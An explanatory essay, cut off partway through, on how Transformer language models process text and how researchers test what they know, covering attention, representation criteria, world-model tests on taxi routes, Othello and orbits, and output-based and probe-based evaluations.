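# Internal representations in Transformers and how to test what the models know

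## How a Transformer processes text, and what it would mean for it to know something

A Transformer is a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Nearly all current language models are Transformers, including the GPT, Claude and Llama series. Their basic training has a single aim, to predict how a text continues. Nobody gives the model a map, a table of facts or a set of physical laws. A trained model will still complete "Marseille lies on the coast of the" with "Mediterranean", and it does the same for thousands of other places.

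The model could produce this answer in at least two ways. It might contain something that stands for Marseille and its position, and produce the answer from that. Or it might contain a huge stock of regularities about which words tend to follow which, with nothing that corresponds to a city or a coast. The output can look the same either way, so researchers have examined the numbers inside the model, and philosophers have asked what those numbers would have to be like for the model to count as knowing something. Both inquiries depend on how the network works.

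### From text to predictions

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of "camembert", which might become "cam", "emb" and "ert". The model has a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for every token in its vocabulary. A small research model might use 512 numbers per token, and a large one many thousands. Training shapes these vectors, and tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to end up with similar vectors. The vector for "dog" is the same whether the dog bites or gets bitten, so the model also encodes each token's position to keep track of word order.

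As output, the model produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Take the text "The capital of France is". If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7 and the text does continue with "Paris", the penalty, or loss, is −ln 0.7, about 0.36. At a probability of 0.1, the loss would be about 2.30. Training repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens, each time adjusting the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss. Whether a statement is true affects training only through what the text says. If the training text kept repeating that the capital of France is Lyon, the same procedure would raise the probability of "Lyon".

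The GPT models predict text from left to right, so at each position they can use only the current token and those before it. BERT, a 2018 Google model used in many of the early experiments, fills in hidden words from the text on both sides.

### Layers and the residual stream

Between the first vectors and the final probabilities lies a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has two parts: a self-attention module, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron"), which transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector that it receives. Each adds its output to it. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as

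h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h holds the vectors of all tokens on entry to the layer and h″ holds them on exit. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything that the attention modules and MLP layers have added so far. This is convenient for anyone who wants to look inside, because it allows them to ask what one component contributed, or to stop the computation at a chosen layer, read off the vector for one token and perhaps change it. The vector at one layer for one token is an activation.

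An MLP layer computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where b₁ and b₂ are learned constants. The matrix W₁ turns the vector h into a much longer one, the nonlinear function σ transforms each of its entries (the original version replaced negative numbers with zero), and W₂ returns the vector to its old length. Without σ, each output would be just a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. According to Barez and colleagues, attention modules mainly move and combine information across positions, while MLP layers often transform it and retrieve stored facts. After the last layer, another matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

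### Self-attention, with numbers

A self-attention module consists of several attention heads that run side by side. Each head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, which yields three shorter vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key sets how much information flows between them, and the value is the information that flows. In one line, the head computes

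softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one per row, and d is the length of a query or key.

Suppose the text so far is "France's capital", split into the tokens "France", "'s" and "capital", and a head with d = 4 is updating the vector for "capital". Let the query of "capital" be (1, 1, 1, 1). This and the other numbers are made up, and the value vectors have only two entries to keep the sums short.

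| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.79 | (1, 0) |
| 's | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | (0, 1) |
| capital | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | (1, 1) |

The dot product of query and key (multiply entry by entry, then add) gives 4, 0 and 0, and division by √4 gives scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Here e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, so the total is 9.39 and the weights come to 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, which add up to 1 before rounding. The head then mixes the values in these proportions:

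0.79 × (1, 0) + 0.11 × (0, 1) + 0.11 × (1, 1) ≈ (0.89, 0.21)

using the unrounded weights. A last matrix brings this result to full length, and the head adds it to the residual stream at "capital". The vector there now carries information that came mostly from "France", and a later MLP layer can work on the combination and raise the score of "Paris".

If all three scores had been equal, the head would have taken a plain average. If the top score had been 4 instead of 2, "France" would have received a weight of about 0.96. Vectors with many entries tend to produce large dot products, and dividing by √d keeps these from giving nearly all the weight to a single token. In a left-to-right model, tokens after the current one get a weight of exactly zero.

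The matrices stay fixed after training, but the attention weights depend on the text, so the same head can link "capital" to "France" in one sentence and to some other country in the next. Self-attention is also the only step at which one token's vector can affect another's, so any information about France in the activation at "capital" must have arrived through an attention head. However, an MLP layer may have computed most of the representation before or after the transfer. A large attention weight also does not show whether or how later layers use the information.

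### Four claims about a city

Suppose a model processes the sentence "She moved to Marseille". A researcher might make any of the following claims about the activation at "Marseille" in a middle layer, each stronger than the last.

1. The city's location is decodable. A probe, which is a small classifier or regression that someone trains on the model's activations, can predict latitude and longitude from them, including for cities that played no part in the probe's training.
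2. The model uses the location. An intervention, meaning a deliberate change to the activation during a run, alters the output in the way that a different location would.
3. The model has a world model of the region. Its activations for many cities stand in relations that match the relations among the cities themselves, and the model produces its outputs by way of that structure.
4. The model knows, or at least believes, that Marseille is in southern France.

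It is easy to slide from the top of this list to the bottom, but each step can fail.

Take decodability without use. Marseille turns up in the training text near French names and French phrases, Oslo near Norwegian ones, and the vectors of the two cities will differ accordingly. A regression could convert these traces of language into rough coordinates. The model might still complete the sentence about the coast from a memorised phrase, in which case erasing the coordinates would change nothing. Millière and Buckner compare the situation to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments someone could work out the word from the ripples, and nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. (A failed probe proves little in the other direction, because the information may be there in a form that this probe cannot pick up.)

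A model can use a representation of location without having a world model. Suppose an experimenter edits the activation so that it encodes Marseille's location as Norway, and the model then completes "Marseille is in the country of" with "Norway". The model uses the encoded location to answer that question. But if it still gives Toulon as the next city along the coast and the euro as the local currency after the same edit, this is the result we would expect from separate associations for each kind of question, without an underlying map.

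A world model can exist without knowledge. A network trained on Tolkien's novels might have an excellent map of Middle-earth, with every distance right, and not know where any real place is. A map of France might be well organised and constantly used but still put Marseille in Brittany. It can also be unclear whose view an output expresses. The first part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), by Millière and Buckner, points out that a model will tend to give correct facts about birds when told to answer as a bird scientist, but may claim that birds are robots when told to answer as a conspiracy theorist. Both answers could draw on the same internal structure, so calling either one the model's belief takes further evidence. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four requirements for a representation to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence,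 uniformity and use.

### When an activation represents something

The word "representation" has two meanings in this literature, and the difference matters. People in machine learning often apply it to any activation at all, as Harding observes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). Philosophers of cognitive science reserve it for a state whose content helps to explain what a system does, so that one can say the system would have failed at the task had it not represented the property. Harding took conditions that many of these philosophers accept and worked out how to test them on language models. She considers a system that performs some task, and the pattern of activations that the task's inputs produce at one place in the network. On her proposal the pattern represents a property if it meets three criteria:

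- Information: the pattern bears information about the property.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong for some input.

The standard measure of the information an activation h carries about a property Z is I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z and H(Z|h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known. For example, if half the words in a sample are nouns and half are verbs, the uncertainty about a word's class is 1 bit. If knowing the activations reduces it to 0.2 bits, they carry 0.8 bits of information about word class.

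Carrying information about something is a weak requirement for representing it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the standard philosophical examples: smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature. The paper notes that if representing required nothing more, language models would face no special barrier to representing the world. But smoke would then represent fire too, which is a reason to require more.

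Harding explains use as a counterfactual. A system uses the information in an activation if its output gets worse at the task when that information is reduced, in whatever form the later layers read it, and everything else in the activation stays the same. Reducing the information is hard because nobody knows in advance how the later layers read it, and keeping everything else the same is hard because the same numbers usually carry several properties at once.

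To argue that a model can misrepresent something, she imagines that BERT, after further training to judge grammar, wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". A natural explanation is that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. That makes sense only if an activation can represent a noun as a verb and lead the later layers to treat it as one. Smoke cannot misrepresent fire in this way. If an activation consistently made a model treat Marseille as an Atlantic port, it would be a wrong representation of the city's location, which is different from having no representation.

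Other philosophers have objected to parts of this. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that Harding ties representation too closely to a particular task. On her account, the same activations might represent a city's location when the model answers geography questions but not when it translates a menu. The paper objects that this makes claims about representation less general and so less useful as explanations. It would also drop misrepresentation from the list, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* likewise finds that criterion redundant for its own purposes. Harding presents the criteria as building blocks that different theories can combine in different ways, rather than as necessary and sufficient conditions.

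For testing, misrepresentation seems worth keeping as a criterion because it suggests an experiment that the other two do not. If damaging an activation lowers performance, that shows only that something in the activation mattered. If researchers write a specific false value into the activation and the model gives the wrong answer which that value implies, the result is much harder to explain unless the activation represents the property.

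### What counts as a world model

A world model involves many properties and the relations between them, whereas information and use concern one property at a time. Millière and Buckner define a world model, for language models, as internal representations of the world that allow a model to parse and produce language consistent with real-world knowledge and dynamics. They add that a world model must not only link words to things but also capture overall features of the environment in which those things exist and interact. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) quotes a shorter version from the same two philosophers: "structure preserving [...] causally efficacious representations". This means that the representations must match the structure of the domain, and that the match must affect what the model does.

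*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) puts the idea in mathematical form. In its example, a robot's network computes a function from camera images to motor commands. The network uses a given world model if one can split this function into two steps, with an intermediate state that corresponds to the state of the world model. For the cities, the first step would turn text into positions on a map, and the second would read the answers off the map. This condition is demanding because a map in the activations does not meet it if the answers come from somewhere else.

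These definitions are meant to exclude a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, now usually called Blockhead. It stores a reply for every conceivable conversation and looks up the right one. It would converse perfectly, but nothing inside it would correspond to a city. No real model could store that much, but real models can store a lot, so a test that relies on familiar questions will not distinguish stored answers from answers worked out on a map. Millière and Buckner say that there is no standard method for telling whether a language model has a world model, partly because people define the term loosely and partly because experiments that rule out shallow shortcuts are hard to design.

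*Language Models as Agent Models* (Jacob Andreas, 2022) gives one reason why next-token training might produce a world model. Text has hidden causes, such as its author's beliefs and aims and the situation the author describes, and a model that encodes these causes can predict the text with less stored information. For example, a system can store the series 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 number by number, or it can encode "the primes in order", which takes less room and also gives the next number. Similarly, a model that must predict a million sentences about travel in France may do better with a map than with a million separate associations.

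That is a reason to expect world models, but it is far from a guarantee. The second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) names two conditions. The text has to contain enough information to recover the structure, and the pressure to lower the loss has to be strong enough that shortcuts are no longer sufficient. Both conditions are plausible for France, which has millions of travel pages, but not for a village that the training text mentions twice.

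### Whether text alone can supply meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that no amount of training on text alone could teach a model meaning, however well it predicts. They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and the communicative intention it serves. A text-only model receives only form, so they conclude that it has no way to learn how expressions relate to intentions.

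Their illustration has two English speakers, A and B, on separate islands, exchanging telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and starts with no English, but it is good at detecting patterns, and it eventually predicts B's replies well enough to cut the cable and answer A in B's place. Small talk goes smoothly. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it, the octopus may get by with vague congratulations, because A will read meaning into them. Then A writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with a couple of sticks. The octopus has encountered bears and sticks only as words, and according to Bender and Koller it cannot work out a useful reply from words alone.

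The story combines a prediction with a definition. The prediction is that a system trained only on form will fail when a new situation calls for reasoning about actual things. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears and about stranger emergencies, which is evidence against the prediction. That evidence is somewhat weaker than it might seem, because web text contains vastly more about bears than one telegraph cable could carry, and because companies now also train their models on images and on human ratings of answers, which is no longer training on form alone. The chatbots' success doesn't affect the definition, because if meaning is a relation to communicative intentions, good advice from a system without intentions is still only form.

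*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022), probably the strongest published reply, challenges the definition. It starts from conceptual role semantics, the view that a term's meaning lies in its relations to other terms within a system of concepts. "Uncle" means what it does largely because of how it connects with "brother", "parent" and "child", and someone can master those connections without ever pointing at an uncle. In a language model, the connections would consist of the distances and angles between vectors, and the way a vector shifts with context. In Millière and Buckner's account of the argument, models handle language as well as they do because this geometry roughly mirrors that of human concepts. On this view, whether a model has meanings is a question about its internal states, and knowing what it was trained on can't settle it.

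Even simple word vectors, which predate large models, correlate significantly with people's ratings of how concepts relate. But similarity captures only a limited part of a concept's role. "Hot" and "cold" have similar vectors because they occur in similar sentences, yet their meaning depends on one excluding the other. Millière and Buckner note that conceptual role semantics traditionally requires inferential connections of this sort, and that it is debatable whether similarities between vectors provide them.

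The reply also leaves out reference, the connection between "Marseille" and the actual city. A network could in principle get all the internal relations right without anything tying them to this planet rather than to an exact copy of it. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that words refer through their history of use in a community, which is how a person can refer to Aristotle without having met him, and that a model trained on a community's text may inherit the connection. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think this history is not enough. They look instead to training on human ratings, which can hold outputs to a standard outside the text, such as whether an answer is true.

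Both sides of this debate can accept that a city's location is decodable and that a model uses it. Bender and Koller can grant that the octopus must have some internal structure that drives its predictions. They disagree with Piantadosi and Hill about the world model, and that disagreement is partly about terminology. Both sides could accept that a network contains a structure with the same shape as the map of France. Bender and Koller would deny that text alone could make the structure about France, except to people who already know the country. Piantadosi and Hill would answer that the shape by itself carries a good part of the meaning.

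The views conflict most sharply over knowledge. On Bender and Koller's view, a text-only model cannot know that Marseille is in France, because it does not grasp what the sentence means. Piantadosi and Hill argue that such a model can grasp meaning, but they do not show that any particular model holds any particular sentence to be true. Experiments on activations can show a good deal about what information can be decoded, whether the model uses it, and how its world model is structured, but they cannot settle whether meaning requires communicative intentions.

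## Testing knowledge from a model's outputs

The simplest way to find out whether a model knows that Marseille is in France is to ask it. This requires no access to activations, so it also works for commercial models whose internals outsiders cannot see. But the answers are hard to interpret. A right answer may come from a memorised phrase, and a wrong one may reflect the wording of the question more than the model's knowledge.

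### Asking for facts

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) built LAMA, an early and influential test of this kind, for BERT and other models of the time. They took facts of the form (subject, relation, object), such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), and wrote one sentence template by hand for most relations. The example becomes "Dante was born in ___", and the model ranks about 21,000 candidate words for the gap. Under the paper's definition, the model knows the fact if it predicts the missing word. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters and no extra training, did surprisingly well. On general questions reworded as gap sentences, the right word was among its top ten answers 57.1% of the time, compared with 63.5% for a purpose-built supervised system. It did very poorly on some relations, especially those where one subject has several correct objects.

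Current models can easily answer most of these questions, so LAMA is now interesting mainly for its definition of knowing, which is too loose in some ways and too strict in others.

A fill-in-the-blank test can overstate what a model knows, because the right word can come from a loose association. A model that answered "London" for every birthplace would be right about some people, so Petroni and colleagues included a baseline that ignores the subject and ranks answers by their frequency for the relation. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) adds two checks. One inserts a negation, so that "Birds can ___" becomes "Birds cannot ___". A model that fills both blanks with "fly" has linked "birds" and "fly" without taking account of the negation. The other puts a misleading word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", and uses only questions that BERT-large had answered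 correctly without it. If the model now answers "talk" instead of "fly", its earlier correct answer was weak evidence that it knew the fact.

Rewording the question is a gentler check. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, wrote 328 paraphrases for 38 relations and compared a model's answers across them. The resulting dataset, ParaRel, scores consistency only on relations with a single correct object per subject, as *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) explains. (A model that names German once and French once as an official language of Switzerland has not contradicted itself.) With n paraphrases there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, and

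consistency = number of pairs with the same answer ÷ n(n−1)/2

Suppose a model is given four paraphrases of a prompt asking which country Marseille is in, and it answers France, France, France and Spain. Three of the six pairs of answers match, so consistency is 0.5, although three of the four answers are correct. If all four answers were Spain, consistency would be 1 and accuracy would be 0. This is why *UniArk* (2024) also measures consistency over only the factually correct predictions. Elazar and colleagues found that consistency was poor in every model they tested and differed greatly between relations.

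LAMA's definition is too strict because a wrong answer to one template does not show that the fact is absent. For some relations Petroni and colleagues found other templates that worked better with a given model, and they concluded that their scores are a lower bound on what it knows. Scoring rules can hide even more than wording does. One partly trained version of OLMo-3, an open language model, scored 15.5% on arithmetic word problems, partly because it often answered the question and then went on to invent another one, from which the scorer picked up the wrong number. When researchers cut its output at the end of the first answer, the score rose to 53%. (A model's activations may also carry an answer that it does not state, which a test of outputs cannot detect.)

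### What a little training brings out

The OLMo-3 example comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which studies how far a model can improve with brief further training. The paper mostly uses checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Two checkpoints of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 each solved 3.5% of 200 arithmetic problems. Both then had the same 500 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers, a checker rewards the correct ones, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. In the best of four runs, the earlier checkpoint reached 8.5% and the later one 55%, a large difference that their initial scores didn't show.

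That still leaves open how much of the 55% the rewards themselves taught, since they identified the right answers. So Mao and colleagues also replaced the checker with a coin. The model generates four answers to a problem, and each gets a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Training then compares the answers within the group: rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 become weights of +1, −1, +1, −1, which make two of the answers more likely and two less. With a real checker these signs separate right from wrong, but with a coin they mean nothing. In the notation of information theory,

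I(R; C | H, X) = 0

where R is the reward, C is whether the answer is correct, H is the training so far and X is the problem. The proof imagines two runs with identical random draws and different answer checkers. No step of the training consults the checker, so the two runs coincide at every step. Any improvement must therefore come from something other than feedback about correctness.

| OLMo-2 checkpoint | Score before | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
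|---|---|---|---|
| Early pre-training (34 billion tokens) | 0.5% | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of pre-training (3,896 billion tokens) | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Mid-training (5 billion tokens later) | 13.5% | 85.9 points | 26.8 points |

The paper calls these three stages dormant, receptive and autodidactic. Mid-training is a later phase that uses more selective data, including arithmetic problems in a similar style, so the last checkpoint had also been trained more on this kind of task.

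Mao and colleagues used random rewards to train a checkpoint from the end of mid-training, replacing the problems with random tokens but keeping the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs raised the score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%, which is hard to explain unless the model already had most of what it needed. Without the instruction, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. However, only four of the 32 runs with the instruction gained more than ten points, and the average across all 32 was 17.5%, below the starting score.

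The 26.8-point gain in the table is similarly uneven, with nearly all of it coming from four of the eight runs. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean change from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. Answer format is also a problem, because the main scorer accepts a number from almost anywhere in the response. All 15 runs that ended at 50% or more under random rewards fell below 50% when the scorer required the answer line specified in the prompt, and eleven of them fell to zero. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a change in how the model ends its answers. The paper allows for such a shallow explanation and does not claim that a complete method for solving the problems existed before the training. The results do show that a score of 3.5% can be compatible with very different internal states.

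### Two routes to the same corner

The tests so far judge each answer separately, but a world model also has to make the answers consistent with each other. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) worked out what this requires when the world is a deterministic finite automaton, a system with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

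Take a taxi in a street grid. "East, north" and "north, east" may bring it to the same corner, and from there the same turns are possible whichever way it came. A model that has the map should therefore allow the same continuations after both routes. Two different corners must differ in at least one continuation, because otherwise no sequence of turns could ever tell them apart. (For automata with no redundant states, this is the Myhill–Nerode theorem.)

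Checking whether each predicted turn is legal is not enough to test what a model knows. The paper's counterexample is a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that assigns probability 1/7 to every column, regardless of earlier moves, stores nothing about the board. But every column is a legal move until it fills up, so with columns 1,000 discs high the program predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states. Differences between boards affect which moves are legal only after long sequences of moves.

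Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations, using two tests. A model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, 0.01 in the main experiments. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both, as it should. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and finds the shortest continuations that are possible from only one of the states. Recall is the share of these that the model also accepts after only one sequence, and precision is the share of the model's own distinctions that are correct.

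They applied this to Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a taxi ride's origin and destination, then a list of compass directions. One Transformer learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes under randomly varied street lengths, and another from random walks. The table's linear probe predicts the current intersection from the last layer's activations. The last column gives the share of complete routes that stayed valid when the experimenters replaced the model's choice with a random legal one with 10% probability at each turn.

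| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Varied shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new origin–destination pairs. Its compression score suggests that it did this without anything much like a map, and with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's directions, which had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. As a control, they added errors at the same rate to directions from the real map. The resulting drawing was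 much closer to Manhattan, so occasional errors on top of a correct map would not explain the model's drawing.

The training data probably account for some of the low distinction recall. Shortest routes contain hardly any legal turns that lead away from the destination, so a model trained on them should give such turns almost no probability. This does not explain the compression score, because the best way onward from a corner does not depend on how the taxi got there.

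The random-walk model is harder to judge. It failed the compression test for half the states but completed 97% of its routes when half of its turns were random detours. The test counts a continuation with a probability of 0.011 after one route and 0.009 after another as a difference, even though such a small difference would rarely affect a journey. Vafa and colleagues tried other thresholds and rules, but compression seems to be a stricter standard than most driving requires.

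They found a similar gap between training sets in Othello, a board game in which players place discs on 64 squares and turn over their opponent's discs. A model trained on synthetic games did well on both measures and kept playing almost perfectly after forced detours. A model trained on championship games did badly on both and failed as soon as it was forced off course. The tests of legal moves and the probe had shown little difference between the two models. Varied training data seem to help a model recover the structure by taking it into positions that good players and efficient drivers avoid.

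In a last test, several general language models solved small seating puzzles. GPT-4 got every fully specified puzzle right but scored only 0.21 on compression, meaning it often judged further statements differently after two equivalent sets of clues. The best compression score was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters. All of these models are now old, so their scores are little evidence about current systems.

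### What a model learns from a few examples

The taxi-route tests examine a model on its training task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied what a trained model does with a new task. A small set of examples fits many rules, so a learner must favour some rules over others when it generalises to new cases. This preference is its inductive bias. If a model has learned Othello boards, it should tend to favour rules that depend on the board when it learns a new task.

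The inductive bias probe uses a model's outputs, unlike the probes that researchers train on activations.

1. Choose the world model to test for, which assigns a state to every input. For Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board.
2. Give each state a label of 0 or 1 by a fair coin, and collect 100 inputs with the labels of their states.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these examples, which means training it further to predict the labels.
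4. Record its predictions on other inputs, and repeat from the second step with new labels until there are 100 separately fine-tuned copies.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs across all the copies.

Because the labels are arbitrary, the test compares predictions with each other instead of marking each one right or wrong. The score for respecting states, R-IB, is the proportion of input pairs with the same state that get the same prediction. The score for distinguishing states, D-IB, is the proportion of input pairs with different states that get different predictions.

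As a small example, suppose that inputs x1 and x2 share one state, x3 and x4 share another, and three rounds of fine-tuning produce these functions.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Same-state pairs that agree | Different-state pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |

The same-state pairs agree in 5 of 6 cases, so R-IB = 5/6. The different-state pairs agree in 6 of 12, so D-IB = 1 − 6/12 = 1/2.

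Even a perfect learner, which gives every input the label of its state, has an expected D-IB of only 1/2, because two states randomly labeled 0 or 1 get different labels half the time. Its R-IB is 1. A learner that always predicts 0 also has an R-IB of 1, but its D-IB is 0. One that guesses at random has an expected score of 1/2 on both, so D-IB can distinguish perfect learning from guessing only when read alongside R-IB.

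The published scores are rescaled so that, according to the results table, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The appendix describes the rescaling the other way round, but the numbers fit the table's description. Doubling the raw D-IB would give both the perfect learner and the random guesser a score of 1. This probably explains why one untrained network scored 0.990 for distinguishing Othello boards but only 0.228 for respecting them.

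### Planets without gravity

In the paper's main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated planets orbiting a sun under Newton's laws and turned their coordinates into 10 million sequences, totaling 20 billion tokens. They trained a 109-million-parameter Transformer to predict the next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position.

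In Newtonian mechanics, the future of such a system depends on the masses and on the relative positions and velocities. The researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of the model on small datasets whose outputs were simple linear functions of these quantities. The copies' predictions did not follow these functions well. They were often similar for orbits in very different states and different for orbits in similar states.

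They then fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force itself, which Newton's law gives as

F = G·m₁·m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For the planets of our own solar system, they supplied the correct force vectors at 1% of the observations. The predicted vectors elsewhere were poor.

In a larger version with about 10,000 simulated systems, the model had to predict only the strength of the force. A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so it cannot be inferred from the positions alone. The training data therefore included the true force at two moments from each test system, so the model only had to work out how the force changes with distance. The researchers took five samples of the predictions and searched for a short formula to fit each one, using a method called symbolic regression.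 They got five different formulas, none of which was Newton's law. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), does not depend on distance.

For comparison, a simple method that received the true state (masses, positions and velocities) and averaged the two most similar labelled cases led to Newton's law in all five samples. The labels were sufficient for a learner that already had the state, but the Transformer had to extract it from coordinates, which is harder. Pre-training on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses do affect the motion, still led to a wrong law.

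The paper concludes that the model behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. This conclusion may take the formulas too literally. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if the predictions follow no simple law, different samples can easily produce different formulas.

The five formulas are good evidence that the predictions follow no simple law, but much weaker evidence that the model contains five laws.

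### Positions on a line and boards in Othello

The lattice experiment is much simpler. A marker moves along a line of five positions, and each token moves it left, moves it right or leaves it in place. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both take it from position 1 to position 2. The Othello experiment uses openings made of the same moves in different orders, so that a model cannot succeed using only which moves have occurred. In both domains, pre-trained models nearly always choose legal moves. The table compares some of these models with networks that were fine-tuned without pre-training. The LSTM is an older design that carries a running memory from token to token.

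| Model | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, pre-trained | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.456 | 0.718 | 0.438 | 0.681 |
| LSTM, pre-trained | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |

Pre-training raised the Transformer's R-IB on the lattice, but it still scored below the LSTM and the other designs tested. A running memory may suit this task, which amounts to keeping count. On Othello, pre-training did not change the Transformer's R-IB and lowered its D-IB.

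Vafa and colleagues suspected that the models were grouping boards by their legal next moves, since next-token training directly rewards only predicting those moves. The Transformer's D-IB was 0.458 among different boards with the same legal moves, compared with 0.625 among boards with different legal moves. The other designs showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves correct.

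### Whether the world model is missing or unused

These failures may occur because the model has no representation of the state, or because it has one that fine-tuning does not use. Many rules fit a hundred labelled examples, and training tends to find one that is easy to reach from the existing weights. Even if the model uses a representation of the board to choose its moves, fine-tuning could produce a rule based on the set of legal moves instead, which is closer to the output.

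The paper's results give some support to this second explanation. The researchers also trained the Othello models to report facts about the board, such as which player had more discs. The pre-trained Transformer reached 95.6% accuracy, and the one without pre-training reached 75.4%. Pre-training had evidently taught the Transformer something useful about the board, although it did not improve its inductive bias scores for Othello. The 2024 study offers similar evidence from a different model, which was trained on synthetic games and treated different move sequences that led to the same board alike.

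A small experiment with three leading language models of mid-2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, shows that a model can know a law without applying it. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them. But all three models can state that law when asked, so their failure to apply it to unlabelled numbers does not prove that they don't know it.

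Vafa and colleagues still have a reason to test behaviour, because several candidate states may be decodable from the same activations, whether or not the model uses them. If the model doesn't use a representation of the board when it learns new tasks about the board, that representation is also a poor basis for the scientific uses people hope for. Their results are strong evidence that a model can predict accurately without using the true state by default when it learns new tasks, but weaker evidence that the state is not represented anywhere in the model.

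For the planets, the more plausible explanation is that the Transformer doesn't represent masses or forces. Kepler could predict orbits from their geometry without using either, and representing them would do little to improve the predictions of a Transformer that already continues ellipses accurately.

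## Training a probe to decode information from activations

A model can do badly on a test of its outputs even though its activations contain the information being tested. Researchers look for such information by training probes to predict a chosen property from the activations. According to Barez and colleagues, this work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of what activations contain. Probes take little compute and are easy to fit, which is one reason they are still so widely used, but interpreting a high score takes more care.

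### The procedure

Suppose the question is whether a model's activations carry the country in which a city lies.

1. Choose a property for which there are reliable labels. Here it is the country, but it could equally be a word's part of speech, the state of an Othello board or the truth of a statement.
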